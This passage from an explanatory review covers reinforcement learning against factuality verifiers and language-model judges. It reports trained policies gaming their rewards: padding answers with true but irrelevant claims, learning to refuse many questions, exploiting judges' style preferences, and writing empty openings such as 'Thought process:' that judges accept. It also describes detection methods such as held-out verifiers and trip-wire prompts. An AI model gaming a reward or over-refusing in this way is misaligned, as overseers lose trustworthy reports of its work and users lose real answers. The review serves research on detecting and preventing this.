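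### Dropping false claims

Chen and colleagues compared Binary RAR, their contradiction-based reward, with two other rewards: the share of supported claims, calculated with VeriScore, and a language model's rating of overall quality. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B. The AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard benchmarks use a language model to judge the quality of open-ended answers.

| Reward | False claims in long answers | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
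|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 61.9% | 54.7 | 18.7 |
| Overall quality | 65.4% | 55.0 | 18.0 |
| VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.2 | 14.9 |
| Binary RAR | 37.5% | 53.9 | 17.9 |

Both factual rewards greatly reduced the share of false claims, but only VeriScore caused a large fall in answer quality. The policy trained with VeriScore gave true but irrelevant information and replaced useful details with obvious statements. The Meta team saw the same behavior when it left out its relevance term, and the Binary RAR team does not mention such a term when describing its VeriScore reward. The Binary RAR team stopped the VeriScore run after 1,000 steps to limit the damage to general abilities, while other runs typically lasted 2,000.

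A claim verifier can't easily penalise obvious statements because they are well supported. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) uses a "vacuity test" to remove them, checking each sentence against the question alone. If the question already establishes that Carrow Head has a lighthouse, a sentence that repeats this earns no credit.

With Binary RAR, the average number of claims per biography fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the average number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. The policy therefore made about three quarters fewer false claims. These averages don't show whether it kept the same correct claims or replaced some of them with easier ones.

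Training also taught the policy to answer "I don't know" to short questions when the prompt told it to do so if unsure. It did so on 55.2% of questions in PopQA, which covers both famous and obscure subjects. The published figures imply that this avoided about 44 wrong answers per 100 questions and lost about two correct ones. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it avoided about 22 wrong answers per 100 and lost about five correct ones. When the prompt required an answer, accuracy was slightly higher than before training, so training had not erased the policy's knowledge.

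### What the KL penalty restrains

Binary RAR gives no credit for completeness and instructs the judge not to treat missing information as a factual error. A very short answer is therefore the safest, and the KL penalty is the main protection against the model learning to give such answers.

Training with this penalty maximises the reward minus $\beta$ times a measure of how far the policy has moved from the original model. In theory, the best policy under this objective gives each answer $y$ a probability

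$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta},$$

where $\pi_0(y)$ is the original model's probability of writing it. Under a binary reward, all accepted answers have the same $R$, so they keep their original proportions. If the original model wrote one accepted answer twice as often as another, the ideal trained policy does too. A graded reward can overturn these proportions. With $\beta = 0.001$, scoring just 0.01 higher makes an answer $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as likely relative to its rival.

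The penalty does not remove the incentive to write less, because short answers pass more often. Suppose 80% of the original answers to a question are detailed and 10% of those pass, while the other 20% are short and 60% of those pass. Short answers then make up 60% of accepted answers, and the ideal policy would produce them 60% of the time.

Real training does not reach this ideal, and a weak penalty lets the policy drift toward the easiest answers. In one Binary RAR test with $\beta = 0.001$, the policy gave short, uninformative answers and its AlpacaEval score fell. Raising $\beta$ to 0.003 prevented this. The main Qwen3-8B run used 0.001 without a similar drop, so the required strength probably depends on the model.

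### Three variants that the policy exploited

The team also changed the reward in three ways, and the quality of the answers fell each time.

The conflict-only variant split the answer into claims and rewarded the share that the evidence did not contradict. The policy could therefore raise its score by adding safe claims instead of correcting errors. For example, if the evidence contradicts two of the ten claims in an answer about a lighthouse, the answer scores 0.8. Adding ten correct facts about other lighthouses raises the score to 0.9 without fixing either error. The policy learned to add such correct but less relevant statements. Under Binary RAR, both versions of the answer would score 0.

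Another variant gave a reward of 1 if VeriScore judged at least half of the claims to be supported. The team found that this reward was still sensitive to the style of the answer. Although the reward is binary, the policy can still exploit it by padding an answer to dilute its errors. An answer with four supported claims out of ten fails, but adding three obvious, supported claims brings it to seven out of thirteen, and it passes.

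The rating-based variant used the same judge as Binary RAR and also checked the whole answer, but scored it from 0 to 10. The policy exploited the judge's tendency to give higher scores to certain styles of answer. With Binary RAR's two possible scores, a change of style affects the reward only if it changes the verdict.

### Shorter answers and more refusals

Wang and colleagues trained two policies, MiMo-7B and Qwen3-4B, requiring support for every claim and using no KL penalty. The table shows the versions that also had to summarise their reasoning for the judge to check. FActScore tests biographies, LongFact tests long answers on many topics, and Facts Grounding tests answers to questions about a supplied document. The last column is calculated from the other two.

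| Policy and test | Claims per answer | Share correct | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-7B, FActScore | 19.7 → 11.3 | 19.1% → 27.2% | 3.8 → 3.1 |
| MiMo-7B, LongFact | 23.3 → 15.9 | 84.7% → 91.2% | 19.7 → 14.5 |
| MiMo-7B, Facts Grounding | 14.2 → 5.4 | 85.2% → 94.0% | 12.1 → 5.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, FActScore | 16.6 → 8.0 | 28.7% → 75.7% | 4.8 → 6.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, LongFact | 22.6 → 14.7 | 89.9% → 97.3% | 20.3 → 14.3 |
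| Qwen3-4B, Facts Grounding | 8.5 → 4.2 | 83.6% → 93.1% | 7.1 → 3.9 |

On LongFact, Qwen3-4B lost about six correct claims per answer while removing about two false ones. On biographies, it removed about ten false claims and gained one correct one. How many correct claims are lost when answers get shorter depends on how accurate the policy was to begin with, because dropping claims from an answer that is already 90% correct mostly removes true ones. Binary RAR's claim counts come from biographies, where most of the original claims were false, so the same reward might have removed more correct claims on an easier test.

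Like other all-or-nothing rewards, this one favours short answers, and the deduction of up to 0.2 for thin answers may be too small to offset this preference. If each claim is correct 95% of the time, independently of the others, a 4-claim answer receives an average reward of 0.61 even after the full deduction, compared with 0.46 for a 15-claim answer.

The team tried two other remedies, and neither solved the problem. One gave a bonus when a language-model judge rated the new answer more informative than the original model's. The bonus hardly increased the number of claims. Wang and colleagues suspect that the judge, though it was supposed to ignore accuracy, preferred the shorter answers because the original ones contained so many errors. The other remedy rewarded the number of claims relative to the original answer. Answers became longer late in training, but accuracy on all three tests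 was the lowest of any version.

The second remedy gave credit for every claim, including false ones. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) describes a reward that pays only for correct claims and charges a fixed cost, $\epsilon$, for each claim:

$$R = \sum_{k=1}^{N}(z_k - \epsilon),$$

where $z_k$ is 1 if claim $k$ is correct and 0 otherwise. A claim with probability $p$ of being correct adds $p-\epsilon$ on average. Without the cost, even a claim with a 5% chance of being correct would be worth adding, and the policy would have an incentive to produce as many as possible. With a cost of 0.3, only claims with more than a 30% chance are worth adding.

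Some of the fall in claim counts came from refusals. In a human review, Wang's team found that Qwen3-4B refused about 30% of the biography questions after training and MiMo-7B about 20%. The team counted an answer with no claims as fully correct. The share of fully correct biographies by Qwen3-4B rose from 5.0% to 44.2%, and refusals may account for as many as 30 of those 44.2 points. The MiMo version in the table had 10.0% fully correct biographies, which is below the reported 20% refusal rate. Either some refusals also contained claims or the 20% refers to another version.

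The policies learned to avoid wrong answers faster than they learned to give correct ones. On TriviaQA, a trivia dataset, MiMo's error rate fell sharply in the first 40 steps, and its accuracy rose noticeably only after that. On the much harder SimpleQA, wrong answers fell from 51.1% to 14.2%, while correct answers rose only from 1.9% to 2.2%. This caution also depended on the prompt. In a separate experiment, half of the training prompts included an instruction to answer "I don't know" when a question was unanswerable. With the instruction removed from all test prompts, the policy no longer identified any of the unanswerable questions.

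### Why the habits differed

The reward for an answer without claims helps explain why some policies learned to refuse and others learned to pad their answers. The next table assumes that the policy can either refuse or make a single claim, and that the verifier is always right. It leaves out other reward terms, such as those for format and relevance. It also includes KnowRL, a training method for short questions that was reproduced in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*

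| Reward | Correct | Refusal | Wrong | Answering pays if the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, precision term | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Wang and colleagues, short questions | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 10% |
| KnowRL, correctness term | 2 | 1 | −1 | 67% |
| Binary RAR | 1 | 1 | 0 | Never |

The Meta reward gives nothing for a refusal, so a policy that has learned little about Leon Wildes scores higher by writing about immigration law. With Binary RAR, a refusal gets the same reward as a correct answer, without the risk of being wrong. If the reward were the only consideration, refusing every question would be at least as good as answering.

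GRPO and the KL penalty together keep refusals selective. If the policy already answers a familiar question correctly in all eight attempts, every reward is the same, so training doesn't favor refusal. If seven attempts are wrong and one is a refusal, the refusal receives an advantage of about 2.5 and becomes much more likely. This requires the original model to refuse occasionally, which Binary RAR describes as a benefit of starting with a fully trained model.

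Models can also learn to refuse instead of making claims. In the reproduction of KnowRL, every run that skipped the initial fine-tuning or used the published learning rate ended up refusing almost everything. The original KnowRL model also declined to answer most SimpleQA questions, but its score rose because the metric ignored refusals.

The choice between binary and graded rewards seems to matter less than the Binary RAR results suggest. Wang and colleagues replaced their all-or-nothing factual term with the share of supported claims and changed nothing else in the reward. The graded version was slightly better by the share of correct claims, but its advantage was limited when they counted fully correct answers. Besides having only two possible scores, Binary RAR differs from a VeriScore reward because it looks for contradictions rather than support and checks the answer as a whole. The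 poor result from the 50% threshold is further evidence that having only two scores is not enough.

Wang's team also reports that, in preliminary experiments, training with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge worked better than training with Gemini Flash, which was more lenient on questions about a supplied document. This fits Arunkumar and colleagues' finding that lenient errors do more damage, but Wang's team gives no figures for the comparison.

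### Would another verifier find the same gains?

*Only Say What You Know* trained five models with the Meta reward and with Binary RAR, as baselines for a new method. It measured precision and recall with VeriScore, using GPT-5 as the judge. Recall here is the number of supported claims as a percentage of a typical number for that kind of question, capped at 100%. The table shows averages over five sets of questions.

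| Policy | Precision: original | Meta reward | Binary RAR | Recall: original | Meta reward | Binary RAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 55.1% | 55.5% | 54.9% | 75.0% | 73.4% | 73.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.2% | 60.3% | 62.7% | 79.4% | 78.0% | 76.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.7% | 64.9% | 63.8% | 79.9% | 81.1% | 80.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 56.4% | 54.4% | 54.6% | 63.2% | 73.5% | 74.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.9% | 63.0% | 62.6% | 67.7% | 80.6% | 81.0% |

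The two rewards gave nearly the same results, never differing by more than 0.7 points on the score that combines precision and recall. More surprisingly, neither improved precision much. The Meta team had reported a gain of 23.1 points for Llama-3.1-8B, but here the gain was 0.1 points. In the Binary RAR paper, the share of correct claims in Qwen3-8B's biographies rose from 23.8% to 54.2%, but here it fell from 30.7% to 29.6%.

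The studies used different training prompts and judges, and researchers may tune a baseline less carefully than their own method. These results therefore do not refute the earlier ones, but they suggest that the gains depend heavily on how models are trained and measured. The Llama models produced many more supported claims, but VeriScore cannot distinguish useful details from padding like that in the Leon Wildes answer.

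*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* provides some evidence on padding. It reproduced the Meta method with a tenth of the training. Precision rose by only 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 points on general questions, and the number of supported claims fell. The reward hardly changed, so this run is weak evidence of what full training would do. In a comparison of five methods on the same base model, 36% of the biographies from the policy trained with the Meta reward contained true but irrelevant claims. Removing irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 15 points for every method that gave long answers, so the problem is not limited to one reward. The choice of evidence source, judge and typical claim count each affected the scores more than any training method did.

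The original studies varied in how much their tests differed from their training rewards. The Meta team used the same procedure and search engine for both and warned that training might adapt the policy to the procedure's quirks. The Binary RAR team's test differed more from its reward. They trained with a Qwen model that looked for contradictions in whole answers and tested with GPT-4.1-mini, which looked for support for each claim. Wang and colleagues switched to Gemini for biographies and LongFact but kept the training judge for Facts Grounding. MiMo's share of fully correct answers rose by 44 points on Facts Grounding, compared with 9 and 20 points on the other two tests. Qwen3-4B showed no such difference, so the shared judge may not explain MiMo's larger gain.

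Changing the judge can reveal that a policy has exploited a particular judge's mistakes, but it won't reveal padding if the new judge also counts only supported claims. In the Meta experiment, the policy with the lowest win rate had the highest precision under the test verifier, 74.5%. The problem became visible only because GPT-4o had also compared the answers for overall quality.

Such comparisons might also favor a policy that confidently invents details over one that leaves them out. When the Binary RAR team corrected a factual error in one answer, a language model's quality rating rose by just 0.1 on a ten-point scale. The Meta team, citing the cost, did not have people check its long answers, so its evidence that relevance recovered without a loss of accuracy comes entirely from language models.

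## Do models learn wording that the verifier accepts?

The policies in those projects changed what they asserted, but a policy could also keep its claims and learn to phrase them in ways that the verifier is more likely to accept. Compare two sentences about Carrow Head:

- The lighthouse entered service in 1871.
- Keepers first lit the lighthouse's lamp in 1871.

Both sentences give the same date for the same event, and anyone could check either against the statement on the heritage charity's page that keepers "first lit the lamp in the autumn of 1871". If a judge accepts the sentence about the lamp and marks the other as unsupported, its verdicts differ because of the wording. Training would then make the accepted wording more common, and the reward would rise with no gain in accuracy.

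No published training run appears to have isolated this effect for a verifier that searches for evidence and checks claims one by one. The existing evidence comes from tests of untrained judges and from training runs with other kinds of reward.

### How wording could change a verdict

A policy could echo the text that the search is likely to find. VeriScore uses the claim as its search query, so a claim worded like the charity's page is more likely to bring that page up. *Fact or Facsimile?* (2025) shows how strongly search models can depend on similar wording. The researchers had GPT-4.1 reword correct answers to resemble the question as little as possible while keeping their meaning. When they retested two text-ranking models, each on only the questions it had originally got right, accuracy fell to about 30% for both. This is close to a worst case, because the rewording was meant to remove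 the resemblance, and the models were ranking answers to questions rather than web pages for claims.

A contradiction-based reward instead gives the model an incentive to use unusual wording. Binary RAR finds passages by matching keywords, so it might miss the passage that contradicts a false claim if the claim is worded unusually.

Broader terms could also help a claim pass. "Thomas Ord was the first keeper" needs a page about keepers, while "Thomas Ord was associated with the lighthouse in its early years" fits a page that calls him a builder, a supplier or a keeper. This is a borderline case, because the broader sentence is a weaker claim and should pass more often. The wording becomes an exploit when the judge accepts the broader sentence more often than the change in meaning justifies.

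Finally, a policy could add wording that makes a claim sound authoritative or careful. The tower is 23 metres high, so "According to official records, the tower is 32 metres high" and "The tower is approximately 32 metres high" are both false.

### Caution helps more than confidence

Wu, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?*, tested how the style of a claim affects 11 open models with 2 to 38 billion parameters. They paired each claim, taken from a scientific paper, with the original table or figure, which supports it, and with an altered version, which refutes it. Because the same sentence appears with both, differences in style between true and false claims cannot distort the results.

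The team had GPT-OSS-120B reword the claims, with instructions to keep their meaning. Each judge then gave ten verdicts on every pair, and the team recorded how often the judge answered "support". The table shows the average change across the 11 judges, calculated from the published results.

| Change to the claim | Acceptance when the evidence supports it | Acceptance when the evidence refutes it |
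|---|---|---|
| More cautious tone | +4.2 points | +5.9 points |
| One cautious word, such as "approximately" | +1.4 points | +2.5 points |
| Rewritten to impress reviewers | −2.5 points | −0.6 points |
| Grammar corrected | +0.1 points | +1.0 points |

A cautious tone made all 11 judges more likely to accept refuted claims, by 2 to 9 points. Writing to impress did not have this effect, and it made several judges less likely to accept claims that the evidence supported.

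Some of the effect of cautious wording is reasonable, because "roughly 30%" is true in more cases than "30%" and a careful judge should accept it more often. Wu and colleagues removed rewrites that added a cautious word before a number or a comparison, and the shifts remained. But their filter could not catch every change in meaning. Four of the team's researchers judged that 82% of a sample of rewrites had kept the original meaning, though they often disagreed about which ones had not (kappa of 0.25).

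These shifts changed few final verdicts. Most judges gave nearly the same verdict in all ten runs, so moving the average by a few points rarely changed the majority, and accuracy stayed about the same for most models. The shifts are more of a concern in a reward than in a benchmark. If half of an answer's claims are false, a cautious tone would raise its factual precision by about 0.05 on average. In the Meta project's reward, an answer gained 0.1 for beating the reference answer, so rephrasing alone could add half as much reward as that. The reward could also be highly exposed to this effect from the start of training, because language models already write cautiously. Applying these results to a reward is an extrapolation, because the judges read tables and figures, not search results, and nobody trained a policy on their verdicts.

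*Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) includes a preliminary test on FEVER claims in their original, partly reworded and fully reworded forms. The test measures how often a set of possible verdicts contains the right one and how large that set has to be, but not whether rewording makes a judge accept more claims.

### A policy that learned to write "Thought process:"

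The best-known case of a policy exploiting a judge with empty text comes from *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, July 2025). The paper describes a training run in which Qwen2.5-72B judged the policy's answers by comparing them with reference answers. The policy stopped solving the problems. Its answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and consisted of openings such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge marked as correct. Gupta and Joshi report that 94% of the policy's outputs were eventually "Thought Process:" alone.

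Zhao and colleagues then gave ten empty responses to a range of judges, using questions from five datasets. The responses included a blank space, a colon and the word for "solution" in several languages. None of them answers anything, so every acceptance is a false positive.

| Judge | Average false positive rate | Highest rate for one response on one dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
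| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained as a judge | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| The same, with added empty answers | 0.1% | 2.9% |

The commercial models did better than the large open ones, but their results varied. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted under 1% of the empty responses on a dataset covering many subjects and 28% on competition mathematics. Among the Qwen models, the 72-billion-parameter version was far easier to fool than the 7-billion-parameter one. These judges date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones may be more resistant.

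To fix the weakness, the team took 20,000 questions from an existing set of 160,000 training examples for judges. They had GPT-4o-mini write a solution to each, kept only the first sentence and labelled it as wrong. Such a sentence typically introduces the solution without solving any of the problem. A 7-billion-parameter judge trained on the original examples plus these 20,000 accepted almost none of the ten test responses, none of which were in the training data. It agreed with human graders about as well as GPT-4o did.

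The added examples account for only part of the improvement. A judge trained on just the original 160,000 examples already had an average false positive rate of 1.1%, compared with 12.6% for the general-purpose model of the same size, though the two also used different prompts. The added examples mainly removed the worst remaining cases.

Zhao and colleagues did not train a policy against the repaired judge, but Gupta and Joshi describe a later experiment that tested this kind of repair during training. The researchers searched for text that their judges wrongly accepted, then fine-tuned the judges to reject it. The average number of false positives per training run fell from 655 to 42, and none of the eight runs that had previously collapsed did so again. But a new search found other text that the repaired judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

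An opening phrase asserts nothing, so this does not show the same facts being worded better. A support-based reward would give no credit to an opening phrase or a lone "{".

Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026), in *Gaia2*, report a similar exploit. An agent they were training to carry out tasks in a simulated phone learned to fill its messages with meaningless code-like text that confused the judge. They stopped this by adding a general check on message style.

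### Separating style from content after training

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, came closer to measuring wording by itself. They trained a small policy on competition mathematics, using rewards from process reward models, which score the steps of a solution without seeing a reference answer. With one of these models, Skywork-1.5B, the training reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while the share of correct answers never exceeded about 4%.

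The team then had the trained policy solve new problems and reworded its solutions, keeping the mathematics the same. The average scores were:

| Solutions | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Original policy | 0.246 |
| Trained policy | 0.641 |
| Trained policy, reworded | 0.472 |

Rewording removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. Tiwari and colleagues attribute this part to style and the rest to content, where "content" means only the gain that remained after rewording. That remaining gain cannot come mostly from better mathematics, because nearly all the answers were wrong.

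Before training any policies, the team tested whether rewording ordinary solutions changed their scores. The average change was only −0.02 for Skywork's 7-billion-parameter model and −0.01 for a Qwen model. This suggests that a reward can appear insensitive to style until a policy trained on it has found a style that scores well. The comparison is not exact, because the training run used Skywork's smaller model. The paper also does not report how much rewording lowered the original policy's scores on the new problems. If it lowered them too, training would not account for all of the 43%.

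The policy trained with the Qwen reward model ended up writing only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step," which earned full reward because it contained no mistakes. Zhao and colleagues' policy had learned to write nearly the same sentence when trained with a different kind of judge.

### Do claim verifiers have the same weakness?

Chen and colleagues report the results closest to claim verification. Their policy exploited the style preferences of a judge that rated whole answers. They also call VeriScore, a reward that checks answers claim by claim, sensitive to style, but the padding they describe changes what the answer asserts. They did not test reworded answers that made the same claims, so their results cannot show whether VeriScore rewards wording.

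The MedAgent-R1 policy hardly increased its word overlap with the retrieved evidence, which is some evidence against echoing. But a policy can adopt a favoured phrase without changing overall overlap much, and the team did not test how different wordings of the same claim scored.

Claim extraction might provide some protection, because the judge receives the extractor's version of a sentence rather than the policy's. If the policy writes, "Official records confirm that the tower stands approximately 32 metres high," the extractor might return, "The tower of Carrow Head lighthouse is approximately 32 metres high." This removes the appeal to official records but correctly keeps "approximately", since deleting it would make the claim more precise than the original. An extractor will probably also keep most of the policy's nouns and verbs, so words that echo a source would still reach the search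 engine.

Extraction can also create a new weakness, because VeriScore's extractor is supposed to skip uncheckable statements. The policy might write, "It is easy to picture the crowd on the headland as the lamp was lit for the first time in 1817." This gives a false opening date, but the extractor may treat the sentence as imagination and skip it. If the answer also contains two supported claims, its factual precision is 2/3 when the extractor includes the date and 1 when it does not. This example is hypothetical but worth testing, because the false claim would go unpenalized even if the search and the judge made no errors.

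Binary RAR and MedAgent-R1 have no separate extractor, so their policies control the exact wording that the judge reads.

### An experiment that would settle it

Researchers could measure the effect by taking answers from the same policy before and after training, and having another model reword them in a neutral style without knowing which were which. The training verifier, a held-out verifier and human reviewers would then check both versions of every claim. Let $V$ be the share of claims accepted in the policy's own wording and $V'$ the share accepted after rewording. The gain from learned wording is

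$$W = (V_{\text{after}} - V'_{\text{after}}) - (V_{\text{before}} - V'_{\text{before}}).$$

The part of the formula that covers answers from before training corrects for any effect that rewording has on ordinary text. Tiwari and colleagues' results lack this comparison. The table shows an invented outcome.

| Who checks the claims | Before training | Before, reworded | After training | After, reworded | $W$ |
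|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training verifier | 50% | 49% | 70% | 60% | 9 points |
| Held-out verifier | 50% | 50% | 61% | 60% | 1 point |
| Human reviewers | 50% | 50% | 60% | 60% | 0 points |

Here the gain measured by the training verifier is 20 points, of which 9 come from wording that has little effect on the held-out verifier or the reviewers. If $W$ were also large for the held-out verifier but not for the reviewers, the two verifiers would share a weakness, and switching between them during evaluation would not reveal it. If the reviewers' acceptance also fell, the rewording probably changed the meaning.

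Reviewers could reword the whole answer before extraction in one test and each extracted claim in another. Comparing the results would show how much the extractor protects against wording that sways the verifier. Running the check with the original search results and again with a new search would separate the wording's effect on the judge from its effect on the search engine. Reviewers should also establish which claims are true, because a style that helps only true claims may just be correcting the verifier's false negatives.

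Keeping the meaning fixed is the hardest part. In *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026), a language model restated 191,817 claims in several styles, and a second check tested whether each version still made the same main assertion. It passed 97% of the versions that sounded authoritative but only 81% of those that appealed to general agreement. The study's rules also allowed new details that supported the style. This experiment would need stricter rules, because an extractor could turn an added detail into another claim.

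If rewording changed the verdict on 15% of claims, the experiment would also need about 1,500 pairs to estimate the average effect of rewording at one stage of training with a standard error of one percentage point. It would need more if many of the claims came from the same answers. A team that still had its policy from before and after training could generate the answers without a new training run and spend most of its budget on the human reviewers.

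## What detects or reduces exploitation of a claim verifier?

The training verifier cannot show whether accuracy is rising along with the reward, so the usual test is to have a held-out verifier check answers from successive stages of training. Suppose the training verifier accepts 50% of claims at the start and 70% at the end, while the held-out verifier accepts 45% and then 50%. The 5-point gap at the start may only mean that the held-out verifier is stricter. But the gap then widens by 15 points, which means that 15 of the 20 points gained under the training verifier do not appear when the held-out verifier checks the same claims.

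A widening gap may mean that the training verifier is wrong, or that the policy has moved to subjects on which the held-out verifier is too strict. People can find out which by checking a sample of the claims on which the two verifiers disagree.

### Gains that stronger judges reject

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, from Scale AI, measured such a gap throughout training. A seven-billion-parameter policy answered medical and science questions, and a judge checked each answer against a list of criteria. The judge was either GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with a panel of three stronger models on 76% to 83% of criteria before training, or GPT-OSS-120B, which agreed on 92%. The panel (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) played no part in training.

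Every 25 training steps, the team looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit and calculated

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{weight of new credits that all three panel judges reject}}{\text{weight of all new credits}}.$$

With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this rate rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited GPT-4o-mini on medical questions about as much as the smaller policy did. A credit counts as wrong only if the whole panel rejects it, so the measure misses errors that only some panel members catch.

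The gap also mattered on HealthBench, an outside benchmark of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the end of training.

The team also found a warning sign that doesn't require a second judge. They gave the policy the list of criteria, had it write answers, and measured how likely it was to write the same answers without the list. As the policy learns what the criteria require, the probabilities with and without the list move closer together. In every run, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, while the training reward kept rising until the end or close to it. Under the weak judge, a developer watching only the reward would have had no reason to stop. A claim verifier has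 no list of criteria, so a developer would have to use something else, perhaps the retrieved pages, and that version is untested.

### When both verifiers miss the same error

A held-out verifier detects only the errors that it does not share with the training verifier. Suppose training raises the share of false claims that pass the training verifier by 20 points. A held-out verifier with a different judge and search engine might reject 80% of these additional false claims, which would widen the gap between the two verifiers' pass rates by 16 points. If both verifiers use the same search engine, and three quarters of the additional false claims rest on misleading pages that it returns to both, the held-out verifier can catch only 80% of the remaining quarter, and the gap widens by 4 points.

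Changing the judge therefore does nothing about the travel site that dates Carrow Head lighthouse to 1817. A new search engine may rank the heritage charity's page higher, but it will not stop a judge from filling gaps from memory, and another model from the same family has probably learned many of the same false facts. If most websites have copied the error, changing both the judge and the search engine may still not reveal it.

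Judges of very different quality can fail in similar ways. The Scale AI team sorted 53,447 cases in which a judge wrongly gave credit into three types: the judge accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion (36%), assumed something the answer never stated (35%), or credited an answer that matched the topic but not the exact point (29%). GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but in nearly the same proportions. The analysis includes only errors that the panel caught, and the team does not rule out others that the panel also makes.

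Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe a case in which a test may have shared the training judge's bias. They added a known bias to the training judge, a bonus of 0.5 for answers with a chosen feature, and tracked the score with and without the bonus. One policy learned to praise its own answers. It scored 23.7 on a strict test of instruction following, compared with 33.3 for a policy trained without the bonus. But it scored higher on Arena-Hard, where a language model judges the answers, with 10.5 against 8.5. The researchers suspect that self-praise also raised that judge's scores. In a second experiment, on medical conversations, self-praise lowered both scores.

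In the same experiments, exploitation appeared in six of eight runs, as early as step 68 and as late as step 478, so checks have to continue throughout training. Exploitation began sooner when the rewarded feature already tended to occur in good answers, because training then reinforced both together.

### Setting a trip wire

A developer who suspects a particular exploit can test for it directly. *IFDecorator* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) does this for policies trained to follow instructions that a program can check. For example, if a user asks for a blog title inside double angle brackets, the program looks for the brackets, so a policy can pass by putting the word "title" inside them instead of a real title.

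The team wrote prompts, called trip wires, that invite such shortcuts. A program checks the answers for copied placeholders, lists of dummy entries, meaningless repetition and copied section markers. The hack rate is the share of trip-wire prompts on which the policy uses at least one of these shortcuts. The results never affect the reward, because a policy trained on them could learn to avoid the shortcuts the program checks for and find others.

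When only scripts checked the answers during training, the hack rate reached 65.7%. A KL penalty did not prevent the problem. Guo and colleagues report that the hack rate fell from 14.5% to 7.6% when answers also had to pass IntentCheck, a separate judgment of whether the answer does what the user wanted. Without IntentCheck, a policy scored 90.0% on a standard instruction-following benchmark despite a high hack rate, so the benchmark alone would have made it look successful.

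For a claim verifier, a trip wire could be a question about a person who does not exist, such as "What did the engineer Aldous Pryce-Fenwick contribute to lighthouse design?" Every specific claim about his life or work is false, so a language model can mark the answer without searching for evidence. It only has to check whether the answer makes such a claim, which is much easier than checking whether a claim is true.

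This question would test for different habits depending on the reward. With a contradiction-based reward, the habit to look for is an invented biography. With a support-based reward, it is padding with general statements about lighthouse engineers, so the developer should count those as well. Other prompts could test other weaknesses:

- a question whose wrong answer appears on many copied pages
- a question about a child's dose of a drug whose adult dose is easier to find
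- a question about a company's revenue in a year when the accounts also give earlier figures

The developer should first search for the invented name, in case it belongs to a real person. Matching questions about real but obscure people would reveal a policy that passes by refusing everything. Some prompts should also leave out any invitation to express doubt, because the policy trained at Xiaomi stopped recognising unanswerable questions once that instruction was gone. A rise in invented answers from 10% to 20% is nearly three times its standard error with 200 prompts, but only 1.4 times with 50.

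Models already invent biographies before reinforcement learning, so the useful measurement is how much this changes during training, preferably compared with a run that uses another reward. A trip wire also detects only the exploits its designer anticipated. For example, a policy might learn to distrust unfamiliar names but still invent details about real people.

### Why the training record is not enough

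A developer might hope to find exploitation by studying the training logs more closely. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, proved that this cannot work in general. Let $p$ be the share of answers that the verifier accepts and $q$ the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If the verifier never rejects a correct answer, the share of correct answers is

$$C = p(1-q).$$

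The reward depends only on $p$. If the verifier accepts 60% of answers and a fifth of those are wrong, 48% of all answers are correct. If acceptance then rises to 80% but 45% of accepted answers are wrong, only 44% are correct. Writing $\dot p$ and $\dot q$ for the rates of change, correctness falls whenever

$$p\,\dot q > (1-q)\,\dot p.$$

The left side is the loss from a growing share of errors, and the right side is the gain from higher acceptance. The gain can exceed the loss, so a growing error share is not always reward hacking. If the verifier had accepted 80% of answers and 30% of those had been wrong, correctness would have risen to 56%.

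Moya and colleagues also derived when $q$ grows. Let $s_G$, $s_H$ and $s_N$ be the directions in which the policy's parameters would have to move to make correct answers, accepted errors and rejected answers more likely. Under an idealised form of training with very small, exact steps, $q$ grows if and only if

$$(s_H-s_G)\cdot(s_G-s_N) + q\,\lVert s_H-s_G\rVert^2 > 0.$$

The first term is positive when the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour accepted errors over correct answers. For instance, learning to give exact dates might help a policy write both true claims and convincing false ones. The second term is never negative and grows with $q$, so errors that are already common tend to become more common. In the simplest case, a prompt has one answer of each kind, and the policy can adjust each independently. The accepted error then gains relative to the correct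 answer whenever it is already more common.

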